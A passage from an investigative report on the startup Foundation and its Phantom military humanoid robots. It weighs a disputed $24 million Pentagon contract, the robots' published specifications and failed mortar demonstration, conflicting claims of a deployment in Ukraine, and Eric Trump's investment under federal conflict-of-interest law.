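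A sum of several awards best matches what TIME and The Deep Dive reported, and would explain why they mention three military services. But the known awards do not add up to $24 million. The total is $4 million too high with SquadBot at its ceiling and Boardwalk's contracts included, and $19.5 million too low with SquadBot at its committed value. The figure could still be a sum if IHMC's other two contracts are large, or if Foundation counted only part of SquadBot.

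The remaining possibility is that the reports counted a partner's contract as Foundation's own, at its ceiling. SquadBot is a military humanoid contract, it went to Boardwalk's research partner, IHMC, less than a year before the reports, and its ceiling is within $1 million of the reported figure. Probably few other contracts fit so well. Calling it Foundation's $24 million would mistakenly attribute IHMC's money to Foundation and treat the ceiling as money already won. The second mistake alone makes the contract look about 20 times as large as the Navy's commitment.

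The match isn't perfect. $24.8 million would normally round to $25 million, although people often drop the decimals. SquadBot is also only a Navy contract, which does not fit the descriptions of work for the Army and Air Force. Somebody may have combined the large Navy figure with a list of all the services that had funded Boardwalk, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The records are strong evidence that Foundation did not win a $24 million prime contract of the kind Fox Business described. Focal News searched well after any such contract should have become public, and Foundation's own list of five contracts does not include one. The link to SquadBot is less certain, perhaps 75% likely, because it rests on the amount and the relationship between the organisations. Foundation could settle the question by publishing the contract number and its share for each of its five contracts.

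## What the Phantom robot can do

The Phantom MK-1 can walk, carry a moderate load and copy the movements of a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. In July 2026 it failed in front of visitors at a military task that Foundation had shown it doing on video. The company unveiled the MK-2 on 18 November. The new robot's stated specifications are far better, but the only evidence of its abilities so far is the company's own footage.

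### The MK-1's published figures

Most press accounts say Phantom is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds, walks at 1.7 metres a second and can carry 44 pounds. These figures all come from the company. Humanoid Guide's catalogue entry, *Phantom MK1*, lists a similar height and weight and marks the robot "Not Verified".

The MK-1 is about the size of a man, so it can fit through ordinary doorways and reach ordinary handles. Foundation's website lists it as two inches taller than press reports do. The MK-1 cannot get up after a fall, according to a BBC article that Hiru News republished. Someone would then have to retrieve the 176-pound robot, possibly from the open ground it was sent to cross in a soldier's place.

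Phantom's published speed of 1.7 metres a second, about 3.8 miles an hour, is a brisk walking pace. At that speed, the robot would take 29 seconds to cross 50 metres of open ground, while a soldier sprinting at 5 metres a second would take 10 seconds. The published speed is presumably for a robot walking on a level floor and carrying nothing.

The Next Web reports that the robot has eight cameras and no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras are cheap and light, and they give off no laser light that an enemy could detect. But the software has to estimate distances from the images, which is harder in darkness, smoke or dust, or with mud on the lens.

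### The joints

An actuator moves a joint and is usually an electric motor with a gearbox. A small motor spins fast but with little force, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the force. In the cycloidal type that Foundation uses, the motor turns an off-centre shaft, which makes a disc with a wavy edge wobble inside a ring of pins. The ring has one more pin than the disc has lobes, so each full turn of the motor shifts the disc by only one lobe. A disc with ten lobes turns once for every ten turns of the motor, with nearly ten times the turning force. Several lobes press on the pins at once, which spreads the load and helps the gearbox withstand impacts.

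Foundation lists actuator torque, or turning force, of more than 160 newton-metres for the legs, 119 for the shoulders and 20 for the wrists. A torque of 160 newton-metres would hold up 36 pounds at the end of a one-metre bar. But the BBC reports that the MK-1 has no proper wrists yet, so Foundation's website may be describing a simpler joint or a version that the BBC did not see.

Sacra's *Foundation*, a profile for investors, adds that the actuators are back-drivable, meaning that a push on the limb can turn the motor backwards. The company says this takes less than 1 newton-metre of torque, about what the weight of a phone produces when held half a metre from the joint. A limb like this gives way when it bumps into someone. The software can also use the current in the motor to estimate how hard the robot is pressing on something, without a separate force sensor. No independent test supports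 the company's broader claim that its actuators match the performance of hydraulics with the efficiency of electric motors.

### How much the MK-1 can carry

Published figures for the load Phantom can carry vary by a factor of two. Most reports give 44 pounds, but Foundation's page has listed both 20 kilograms (44 pounds) and 40 kilograms (88 pounds). In September Tangermann put it at up to 80 pounds. *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the MK-2, gives 23 to 27 kilograms (roughly 50 to 60 pounds) for the older robot.

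Some of the difference may come from how the robot holds the load. Holding 88 pounds two feet in front of its shoulders would require about 119 newton-metres from each shoulder, which is all the torque the website lists and leaves none for the weight of the arms. A 44-pound load would require half as much. The MK-1 might therefore manage 88 pounds held against its chest but much less at arm's length. For military tasks that involve reaching and placing things, 44 pounds is the better figure.

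### The control system

Foundation calls the software that directs Phantom "Cortex". Combining Pathak's explanation to the BBC with The Next Web's description, a task goes through these steps:

1. A person gives the robot a goal, such as moving a box of supplies into a building.
2. A "reasoning model", trained on examples of the task, interprets the goal and makes a plan. The Next Web describes the system as driven by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For the supplies, the plan might be to walk to the box, grip it, lift it, carry it through the door and put it down.
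3. A "world model" predicts how the surroundings will respond to each movement, for example whether the box will slide or tip over when the robot pushes it. It learned this from internet videos and from data that the robot gathers by handling objects.
4. The software turns each part of the plan into joint movements.
5. A human operator supervises and can take over by teleoperation.

In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, an article for the technology site CNET, Orrall describes taking over the robot using a virtual-reality headset that tracked his hands. The robot mirrored his movements. In the accompanying video, the robot punches, walks and falls over.

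It is unclear how much Phantom does without a human operator. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reported that, according to the company, the robots would not be autonomous and humans would operate them. Seven months later, Pathak told the BBC about a robot that finds its own way to a goal. The Next Web quotes an ambition to "reduce teleoperation needs over time", which implies that Phantom still needs substantial teleoperation. None of these accounts gives how much of a task the software handles or how often an operator has to step in.

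This makes Foundation's videos hard to interpret. If Phantom picks up an object on film, the software may have planned and carried out the movement, or someone in a headset may have controlled it off camera. Either way, viewers can see that the arms and hands can do the job, but they learn much about Cortex only if the software was in control.

The difference would also matter in a war. A teleoperated robot keeps its operator out of danger, but it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it may occupy one soldier the whole time it is operating.

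### The mortar demonstrations

In May 2026 Foundation released a video of Phantom loading a mortar, according to *矽谷新創推武裝機器人上戰場 引發軍事AI倫理爭議* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. A mortar is a tube that fires shells in a high arc. To load one, a soldier holds a shell over the open top with its fins pointing down, drops it in and gets clear.

Focal News reported that the MK-1 failed in a 15-minute attempt in July. In that time, a trained crew with an 81 mm mortar, a common infantry type, could have fired more than 200 rounds, at roughly 15 a minute.

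The difficult part of loading an 81 mm round is gripping a smooth, finned object, turning it the right way and lining it up with a narrow opening. That takes good hands and wrists, and a month earlier the BBC article had described the MK-1's hands as weak and clumsy. Weight is unlikely to have been the problem, since the round weighs about 10 pounds, less than a quarter of the robot's lowest published load.

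A single failed attempt does not show how often the robot fails. Neither does the video, because a company can film many attempts and release the best one. Together, the failed attempt and the video suggest that the MK-1 can sometimes load a mortar, but not reliably. A crew would need near-perfect reliability, since a badly loaded round can kill the people around the tube.

Even a robot that did this perfectly might be the wrong machine for the job. Scott Patterson, who served 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry robotics startup, told Focal News after watching the video: "You don't need a humanoid robot for that. You just make an auto turret." The Next Web reports that Russia is already deploying something similar, a mortar system called the Kurier that loads and fires without human input. A humanoid would have an advantage only if the army wanted to keep its existing mortars,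 or wanted one robot that could load them and then do something else.

### The BBC's visit

When the BBC's reporter visited Foundation's headquarters in June, Phantom was handling coloured children's blocks. Pathak said the company needed data from the robot "just interacting with its environment". This is a reasonable way to train a world model, but it also shows that the robot was still learning some basic skills.

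Pathak then pushed the robot around the room to demonstrate its balance and showed how it walked. This MK-1 had no protection against dust or water, and it had no battery, so it presumably drew power through a cable. Foundation's website labels a picture of the robot's torso as showing batteries, and eWeek wrote that month that the MK-1's battery life was too short for extended deployments. Other units probably have batteries, or the company had removed the battery from this one.

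None of this comes close to a field test. Pathak told the Wall Street Journal that the company had rolled out around ten robots, including "deployments with the Air Force", according to Tangermann's September summary of the newspaper's report. Tangermann does not explain what the robots did there, but wrote that the MK-1 did not appear ready to hold a gun or run into open fire by itself any time soon. The robot had held several guns for TIME photographs in February, which is much easier than using them.

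### A worked example: carrying mortar rounds

Suppose a mortar crew needs sixteen 81 mm rounds that are 500 metres away. At about 10 pounds each, the rounds weigh about 160 pounds in total.

With its 44-pound limit, the MK-1 can carry four rounds at a time, so delivering 16 takes four trips there and back, or 4 kilometres of walking. At full speed that takes 39 minutes, not counting loading and unloading. The crew could fire all 16 in about a minute. Rounds for the larger 120 mm mortar weigh around 30 pounds, so the robot would have to carry them one at a time, and delivering 16 would take more than two and a half hours.

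This gets much worse over longer distances. Drones have made roads near the front in Ukraine so dangerous for trucks that supplies may have to travel the last several kilometres some other way. If the rounds were 5 kilometres away, the four round trips would total 40 kilometres and take six and a half hours. The robot would need dry weather and enough battery life, and it would have to walk the whole distance without falling.

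The MK-1 does better at the smaller job Foundation usually describes, fetching supplies from just outside a shelter. Forty-four pounds is roughly a day's food and water for three soldiers. If the package is 50 metres away, the robot could walk there and back in about a minute. Rain, mud or a single stumble could still end the trip, and the robot would have to grip the package with hands that failed to handle mortar rounds.

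The MK-1 therefore carries too little and moves too slowly to be a serious way to supply a mortar. Its load and speed are adequate for fetching a parcel, but weatherproofing, falls and its hands remain obstacles. Foundation says the MK-2 will fix all three.

### The MK-2

The load that Foundation promised for the MK-2 changed several times before the robot appeared. In April The Next Web reported 175 pounds. In June eWeek reported that Pathak had promised twice the existing robot's load, which would be about 88 pounds. The South Korean report *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026) gave the figure at the unveiling as 90 kilograms, or 198 pounds. These changes were large enough that the final figure needs testing, even though targets often change during development.

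| | MK-1 | MK-2, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 9 in, or 5 ft 11 in on the company's website | 6 ft |
| Weight | 176 lb | About 194 lb |
| Load | Usually given as 44 lb | 198 lb, held close to the body |
| Battery | Too short for extended deployments | 3 kWh, for 4 to 6 hours |
| Dust and water | No protection | IP67 |
| After a fall | Cannot get up | Meant to get up by itself |
| Software | Cortex | Cortex II |

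The MK-1 carries a quarter of its own weight, and the MK-2 would carry slightly more than its own weight. Pathak attributes the improvement to redesigned joints. Antipov reports him saying that the joint modules are about a quarter more compact and that their performance has risen by more than half. If "performance" means torque and the shoulders improved by the same amount, each could now produce around 180 newton-metres. Together they could hold 198 pounds about 16 inches in front of them, ignoring the weight of the arms. The claim is therefore physically plausible for a load held against the chest. Walking over rubble with that load would be much harder, because the robot would have to keep its balance with more than twice its own weight on its feet.

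The battery figures are also plausible. Running for four to six hours on 3 kilowatt-hours means using 500 to 750 watts on average, and Antipov notes that a full load would drain the battery faster. Robert Griffin, the IHMC researcher, said in the BBC article that running time was a problem "plaguing every humanoid company" and that six hours would be "very impressive". A lithium-ion battery of this size would weigh about 33 pounds, yet the MK-2 is only about 18 pounds heavier than the MK-1. Foundation must have saved weight elsewhere, perhaps in the body, since Focal News describes the MK-2 as aluminium and the BBC described the MK-1 as covered in steel.

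IP67 is a standard rating for sealed equipment that lets in no dust and survives half an hour under a metre of water, which is more than enough for rain. Foundation also designed the joint modules so that a crew can replace a broken one on the spot instead of sending the robot to a workshop. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) is a little more cautious than the company and reports that the new version only partly fixes the MK-1's problems with battery life, weather and heavy loads.

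The new software, Cortex II, learns by watching people work. Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks. If so, soldiers could teach the robot a new chore in an afternoon. But the figure is hard to interpret without a success rate, and a robot that has only seen people lift the same crate in the same room may not be able to lift a wet crate on a slope.

AMD was supposed to supply the processors under the July partnership. Jain reported for Reuters that Foundation planned to use the Ryzen AI Embedded line. The companies did not disclose the deal's value. Powerful chips inside the robot would let it run its AI models without a connection to a data centre, so it could keep working when an enemy jams its radio. Neither 이 nor Antipov mentions which processors are in the robot Foundation unveiled.

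By late November the company had released footage of the MK-2 lifting weights on a test stand and operating in water and dust. Antipov points out that no independent test has confirmed that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. Separate tests of lifting on a stand and of sealing also don't show whether it can walk over wet, uneven ground with a load, as a resupply trip would require.

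There is also little information about the new hands, which matter because a stronger back would not have helped the MK-1 load that mortar in July. Pathak told the BBC in June that the next set would move in far more ways and have wrists that help the robot fire weapons. The reports of the unveiling by 이, Antipov and InternetUA focus on strength, endurance and weatherproofing, and none describes the hands.

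### How far the technology has to go

Giuseppe Loianno, a professor who runs the Agile Robotics and Perception Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the market expects far more than the technology can provide. He told Focal News that the gap is "a decade or even more", rather than two or three years.

Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on humanoid robots and runs a marketplace for them, said in the BBC article that today's commercial humanoids can barely handle packing in a warehouse, "let alone open a door". He added that impressive Chinese displays had taken place in highly controlled settings, though things might be different in five or ten years.

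Griffin said leaving such settings is hard, giving the example of a robot that has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way through an unfamiliar interior. He said these systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet", although people see a human shape and assume human abilities. Soldiers have fooled AI systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

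Pathak's public forecasts are closer to Loianno's than Foundation's publicity suggests. He expects it to take five to ten years before robots can raid buildings, and Loianno's estimate starts at ten. They differ much more about the next year or two, when Pathak wants robots to carry supplies near the front. Loianno's estimate is for the technology in general, so it does not rule out robots doing a narrow task like that much sooner.

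The software could also advance faster than he estimated, because AI models are improving quickly and a robot can receive a better model as an update. Hands, batteries and joints improve more slowly, because engineers have to build each version and test it until it breaks. Griffin did not say whether Foundation can make hands that handle a weapon designed for people, only that the company was setting its engineers "extremely hard challenges".

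## What happened on the Ukraine trip

Foundation's two MK-1 robots probably did no work in Ukraine. The company said in February 2026 that it had sent them there, and by June some news reports described them carrying ammunition to soldiers under fire. But in November, Focal News published an account from a journalist who had travelled with the team and said they never crossed the border. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstration took place. No Ukrainian unit or official has publicly confirmed a test.

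### How the story changed

On 26 February, eWeek reported that the robots going to Ukraine would carry no weapons. TIME published the first detailed account in March, which The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. TIME reported that two Phantoms "were sent to Ukraine" that February, initially to support reconnaissance at the front, but did not report who received them, where they went or whether they arrived. LeBlanc told the magazine that what he found in Ukraine was "really shocking", but his quoted remarks are about the war in general, not anything Phantom did there. According to the article, Foundation still wanted to get Phantoms to the front line.

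Within days, other outlets were reporting a delivery. Levytska wrote on 13 March that Foundation had "handed over" the robots to Ukraine. Wilkins placed them at the front in the headline *Company Testing Humanoid Robot Soldiers on Frontlines of Ukraine*. *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) went further by predicting combat in its headline, although the article credits the information to the company. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* was more careful in its text, which said the trip "could represent" the first known evaluation of a humanoid at the front.

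RBC-Ukraine gave the boldest account on 3 June, reporting that the robots had mainly delivered ammunition and supplies to positions under fire and that Foundation's management considered the results a success. This is hard to believe, given the MK-1's problems with weather and falls. TIME's reporter saw a Phantom fall to the floor more than once at the company's headquarters in late February, the same month as the trip.

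Reports also disagreed about whether the tests in Ukraine involved weapons. In June, Pathak told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing, and Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) soon described "armed Phantom units" being tested there. A month later, Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) carried a new forecast from the company. According to Stenlund's Swedish summary of that article, *Humanoida krigsrobotar testas i Ukraina* (2026), Foundation would begin trials of armed uses the following year. If those trials were still to come in July, the June testing in Ukraine had not included an armed Phantom.

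| Date (2026) | Source | What the robots were doing in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| March | TIME | Supporting front-line reconnaissance, as the initial purpose |
| 3 April | Semafor | Tests, with no task specified |
| Late April | Business Insider | A demonstration of moving supplies |
| 30 May | The Next Web | Logistics in hazardous areas, in what the company called the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre |
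| 3 June | RBC-Ukraine | Delivering ammunition and supplies under fire |
| June | The BBC, republished by Hiru News | Undergoing tests by the Ukrainian military, including weaponisation |
| 16 July | Stenlund | Tests already carried out, with armed trials to follow in 2027 |
| 24 November | InternetUA | Non-combat logistics and reconnaissance |

A company that had run a real trial would know whether its robots had done reconnaissance or supply runs, and whether the trial was over. Some of these differences could still be innocent, since a robot can do both jobs.

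### The November account

Focal News published its article on 14 November under a staff byline. It paraphrases Craig Smith, the journalist who accompanied the team, as saying that "they never crossed the border". It also quotes an email in which LeBlanc wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

"They" could mean the team, the robots or both. If the whole team stayed outside Ukraine, LeBlanc cannot have seen what he described to TIME on that trip, although he may have visited at another time. If only the robots stayed outside, his remarks about the war could be accurate. The mistake would then be TIME's reference to him "taking Phantom to Ukraine", which is the magazine's own wording, not a quotation.

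The journalist is probably Craig S. Smith, who interviewed LeBlanc for his podcast Eye On A.I. in *From Zero to 150 Robots in Just 20 Months* (2026). The podcast's directory page describes him as a longtime New York Times correspondent (Eye On A.I., 2026). The episode came out on 19 August, six months after the supposed delivery, yet its description says Foundation is "heading to Ukraine this year to deploy on the battlefield". The interview may have been recorded before the trip, since 20 months from Foundation's start in April 2024 is December 2025. If so, the description probably refers to plans for the February trip and is no evidence of what happened on it.

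Smith does not appear to have published his own account of the trip, so the only evidence from him is one paraphrased sentence. A recording or a dated note from him would be much stronger.

### Who was in a position to know

Smith was there, and he had no obvious reason to play down what he saw, because a reporter who travels towards a war with a robot company presumably hopes to see its robots in the war. He was neither hostile to Foundation nor a booster. When LeBlanc predicted on the podcast that 10,000 robots would be at work within a year, Smith said he remained cautious.

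LeBlanc's email is probably the best evidence, because it went against his own interest. Focal News quoted it 11 days before Pathak fired him, so he was not retaliating for his dismissal, though relations may already have been poor. He had made a similar correction in 2024, when he confirmed General Motors' denial of a deal with Foundation. However, he conceded only that there was no demonstration, which leaves open whether the robots went to Ukraine.

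The correction also came late. In May, Ledan and Thircuir interviewed LeBlanc on their podcast, and their notes for *The Marine Corps Veteran Who Wants to Replace Soldiers with Robots* described the MK-1 as "already being tested on the battlefields of Ukraine". They may have taken that from the press, but they still believed it after interviewing him.

Pathak made the strongest claims and had the most to gain from them, but no account places him on the trip. According to The Next Web, he told CNBC that the testing had proved the robots could make supply pickups that now put soldiers in danger. If LeBlanc's email is accurate, no demonstration took place in February that could have proved this.

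Brave1's denial carries weight because the organisation follows this kind of work closely. It compiled the figures behind eWeek's report that ground robots took part in more than 7,000 Ukrainian operations in January 2026. It would probably have heard about the first humanoid in the war, and would have had good reason to publicise it. A small private trial could have escaped its notice, since Ukrainian brigades get some equipment directly from manufacturers and volunteers, but The Next Web described tests that the US government backed and Ukrainian officials took part in. The article does not name the officials or the American agency.

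The many Ukrainian reports add very little. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* cites only TIME, although the state news agency could have asked the defence ministry. United24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*, from a state-backed outlet, cites Foundation via TIME. The OECD's incident monitor then recorded the story as fact in two AI-generated entries. *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026) says the company delivered the robots for front-line testing, and *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026) says they are "currently performing logistics tasks" in the war zone. In July, the German broadcaster ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) still carried the label "Test with Ukrainian military". These reports repeat a few interviews with two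 founders, so they do not independently confirm the trial.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July, provides some indirect evidence. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reported in September on his new venture, which Fedorov illustrated with an AI-generated video of hypothetical military robots. He aimed to have a humanoid in combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). A former defence minister would be unlikely to present a humanoid in combat as a future goal if two had already spent the spring carrying ammunition under fire. He might still have done so after a quiet supply test behind the lines, so this counts mainly against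 RBC-Ukraine's version.

### Whether the accounts can be reconciled

The March wording is the easiest to defend. Foundation could have sent two robots towards Ukraine that got no further than a neighbouring country, which would make "sent" accurate but "handed over" wrong. This explanation fits Smith's statement, Brave1's denial and LeBlanc's email, but not Pathak's claims about what the testing proved.

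No outlet has reported a second delivery of MK-1s, though one could explain the BBC's report in June that the Ukrainian military was testing two units. That same month, The Next Web still dated the dispatch of the two robots to February. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* describes a further shipment only as a plan, presumably for the MK-2, which Foundation did not unveil until November. Brave1's denial, as Focal News reported it, is not limited to February.

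The robots might also have entered Ukraine without the team, if someone there had agreed to try them. This is possible if Smith meant only the people. But the recipients would have had to learn to operate a robot that still needs a lot of teleoperation, and pick it up whenever it fell. Foundation would also have had a unit to name or footage to show, and LeBlanc could have mentioned the trial in his email.

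It is perhaps 90% likely that no demonstration took place in Ukraine in February, and perhaps 80% likely that the robots never entered the country. The second estimate is lower because it depends on one ambiguous sentence from Smith.

### What Foundation gained from the story

The Navy signed the largest known contract with IHMC the year before the trip, so the trip cannot have led to it. The trip could only have helped Foundation get more work afterwards. But it made the Pentagon money look like payment for a robot that had already worked in a war, and Semafor reported the $24 million deal and the Ukraine tests in a single sentence.

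Without the Ukraine trip, the only evidence that Phantom can fetch supplies is what the company has shown on its own premises. Soldiers do die collecting supplies, and LeBlanc may well have learned about that from Ukrainians. The danger is still a reason to build such a robot, but it doesn't show that Phantom can do the job.

Foundation also presented the war as a source of engineering data. According to TIME, the company wanted a "feedback loop" from real use at the front, and Pathak argued that any new technology first has to reach its customers. In late November, ten days after Focal News published its article, InternetUA still reported that trials in Ukraine had shown that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. It attributed part of this to unnamed eyewitnesses.

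Foundation could have learned all of those lessons without going to Ukraine. Seeing an MK-1 fall over in San Francisco, for example, would have shown that it needed to get up again. TIME's March article already lists waterproofing and larger battery packs among the MK-2's upgrades, so Foundation must have chosen most of those changes before it could have learned much from a trip in February. The MK-2's design is therefore not evidence that the MK-1 was used in the war, though the MK-2 may still be a real improvement.

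The Ukraine story probably helped Foundation most in fundraising. In June, The Next Web reported that the company was seeking $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion, and mentioned the Ukraine testing in the same article. Hardly any robotics startups can tell investors they have a customer fighting a war. If the robots never arrived, Foundation loses that advantage and is left with its research contracts, its factory work and the new robot. It is unclear from public reports what the company told investors privately, or whether it misled any of them.

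### What a field test would have to report

Public accounts of Ukraine's other ground robots show how much detail outsiders can check even in wartime. In 2026 Zelensky said that Russian soldiers had surrendered in an operation without infantry, but he did not specify which operation. 404 Media found a likely match in an assault by the 13th National Guard Brigade Khartiya, north of Kharkiv, the previous December. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of land robots, and the newspaper's reporters had watched footage in which a Russian drone nearly destroyed one of the robots. The Journal did not report that anyone surrendered, so that part of Zelensky's account remained unconfirmed.

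Foundation's public claims consist of a country, a month, the number of robots and a general kind of task. A useful report of a field test would need at least the following:

- The place and date, at least to the nearest district, and how far the robot was from the front. The army could hold back the exact position until later.
- The unit that took part, with a named officer or an official who can confirm it.
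- Each task, with the load, the distance, the ground and the weather. Carrying 20 pounds across a dry warehouse and carrying 40 through mud are different tests.
- The number of runs, including those that the team abandoned.
- Every failure and its cause, such as a fall, a dropped load, a flat battery or a lost radio link, and whether a soldier had to go out and retrieve the robot.
- Operator time, meaning how many minutes of each run a person was controlling the robot, and how many people it took to prepare and repair it.
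- The result for a wheeled or tracked robot on the same job. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler machines to keep winning for now because of their cost and the limits of the technology, and only a comparison could show where legs are worth the extra money.

Business Insider's description of the trip implies at most one successful demonstration, which would be almost no evidence of reliability. Even ten successful trips in a row would not rule out a very unreliable robot, since one that fails on one trip in four still has about a 6% chance of completing ten. Thirty in a row would be much better evidence, because a robot that fails on one trip in ten would manage that only about 4% of the time.

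Foundation could settle the more basic dispute, whether two 176-pound robots entered Ukraine, without revealing anything about a military unit. Export and customs papers would normally record the robots' entry and when they came back.

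## Eric Trump's role and the conflict-of-interest question

Eric Trump invested in Foundation in early 2026, after the government signed all the research contracts whose dates are known, so he probably had nothing to do with them. There is no public evidence that he has used his family's position to get the company new work. But Foundation wants contracts from officials who serve under his father, and federal conflict-of-interest law does little to regulate that.

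### His investment and title

Foundation told Reuters in July that Eric Trump was its chief strategy adviser and had been an investor since early that year, Jain reported. He had the title by March, because The Deep Dive traces it to a TIME article from that month. According to The Next Web, the company says he invested before he became an adviser. That suggests he paid for at least some of his shares, rather than receiving all of them in return for his advice or his name.

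The size of Eric Trump's stake is not public, and some of it may be indirect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a Washington Post story, reported that his defence investments run through American Ventures, the venture capital arm of Dominari Holdings, an investment bank based in Trump Tower. Citing stock market filings, Benzinga's *Trump Sons Back $1 Billion Investment Network* (2026) reported that he and his brother Donald Trump Jr. together own roughly 12% of Dominari, which owns 90% of American Ventures. This gives the brothers a combined indirect stake of about 11% in American Ventures.

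Only a small share of any gain on Foundation would reach the brothers through Dominari, because a venture firm mostly invests other people's money and keeps part of the profit. They would earn more if the American Ventures funds they reportedly put their own money into also hold Foundation shares.

Even a small stake in Foundation could be worth more to Eric Trump than any profit from the disputed contract. At the $3 billion valuation the company was seeking in June, a 1% stake would be worth $30 million. A Pentagon contract mainly helps an investor by making the company look more valuable.

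### What he does for the company

Eric Trump's visible work for Foundation is promotion. On Fox Business on 23 April, he described himself as "coming from hospitality" and said he had seen the robots in action. Mary Trump, the president's niece, transcribed more of the interview in *Cashing In*, a newsletter critical of the family. Eric Trump said the robots "fist bump you, they high five you, they follow your commands", and predicted they would change industry, hospitality and the military.

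The programme's host, Maria Bartiromo, announced that Foundation had "just secured" the $24 million, according to Focal News. In the remarks quoted by the press, Eric Trump did not say how the company got the money or whether he had any part in it.

A Trump Organization spokesperson, Kimberly Benza, told the Post in August that both brothers were "passive, minority investors" in the defence companies they back, with no involvement in "strategic decisions, management, or any activities of these companies". This appears to conflict with Eric Trump's title of chief strategy adviser at Foundation and his television appearance beside its chief executive. Benza's statement may be accurate for most of the companies, but for Foundation, either it is wrong or the title means very little.

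### The criticism from Congress

Benzinga reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded to the interview on social media by asking whether the Pentagon was "just a cash machine for Trump's kids now" and adding, "This looks like corruption in plain sight." Later articles often dropped the words "looks like". Warren was sharing a journalist's post about the broadcast, so her information about the contract came from Foundation's own publicity.

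On 8 May, Representative Robert Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general. An inspector general is a department's internal watchdog. Garcia asked him to investigate five questions:

- Are the safeguards strong enough to stop political appointees from steering contracts to companies in which the president or his family have a financial interest?
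- What stops officials from leaking plans to the family, or from weighing the family's interests when they make a decision?
- Which contracts does the Pentagon have with companies linked to the family? Garcia named Foundation and 11 others.
- Did the department follow every law and rule on each of those contracts?
- Has anyone checked each award for conflicts of interest?

A full answer to the third question would also settle the dispute over the $24 million, because it would have to list Foundation's contracts.

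Garcia, Warren and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth sent Moring a second request on 4 August, published as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026). They asked him to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 that involved a company tied to the family. They also asked him to review how officials made the award decisions and whether anyone passed private information to outside investors. Foundation is ninth on their list of 14 concerns.

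Garcia signed a second request, which suggests that his first had not produced the investigation he wanted. The lawmakers also complained that Moring's office had declined to investigate four other matters, including the Pentagon's role in acquiring a Qatari jet for the president.

Both letters contain the mistake in the April news reports. Garcia cited Fox Business for a $24 million contract. The August letter dates the research contracts to April 2026, although TIME had published the same total in March. Foundation's promoters had reason to repeat the figure because a large new award made the company look successful, and its critics had reason to repeat it because the award made the president's family look corrupt. The error removes most of the lawmakers' evidence about Foundation in particular, but it doesn't make their general questions unreasonable.

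### The official replies

White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said there were "no conflicts of interest" and called the criticism a "tired narrative" that Democrats had pushed for a decade. Joel Valdez, the Pentagon's acting press secretary, said, "No company receives preferential treatment." Both were responding to the Post's reporting on 15 companies, and neither explained how officials had decided on an award to Foundation.

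The Pentagon was more informative in an earlier reply in March, when it told senators how it checks for conflicts of interest. By their account, it only screens the financial disclosure forms of employees who work on contracts. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth on Failure* (2026) presents this as proof that the department has no effective protection against favouritism towards the family. That summary is partisan, but the limitation is real. Disclosure forms list financial interests, such as shares in a robotics company, so they would not show whether a Navy official was afraid to turn down the president's son.

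### What the conflict-of-interest law covers

The main federal statute is 18 U.S.C. 208, which makes some conflicts of interest a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove each of the following:

1. The accused is an officer or employee of the executive branch. Eric Trump holds no government post. The president doesn't count either, because another section, 18 U.S.C. 202(c), excludes him and the vice president from the definition.
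2. The official took part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, for example by recommending or approving a contract.
3. The official knew that the matter would affect a financial interest of their own, or one that the law treats as their own. The law includes the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, and an organisation that the official works for or is negotiating to join.

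That list does not include adult children. Eric Trump is 42, so his shares would not count as his father's even if the statute covered presidents.

A Navy official who approves a contract for Foundation while his wife owns shares in the company has probably committed a crime. If neither spouse owns shares but the official hopes to please the president, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply, although the approval could harm fair competition just as much.

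Other rules cover some of that gap:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What an investigator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of office, 5 CFR 2635.702 | Executive-branch employees, but not the president | An official used their post for their own gain, or for the gain of a friend, relative or private associate |
| Impartiality, 5 CFR 2635.502 | The same employees | An official worked on a contract without clearance, despite a tie to one of the parties that would make a reasonable person doubt their fairness |
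| Federal Acquisition Regulation, part 3 | Everyone who buys for the government | Officials gave Foundation preferential treatment |
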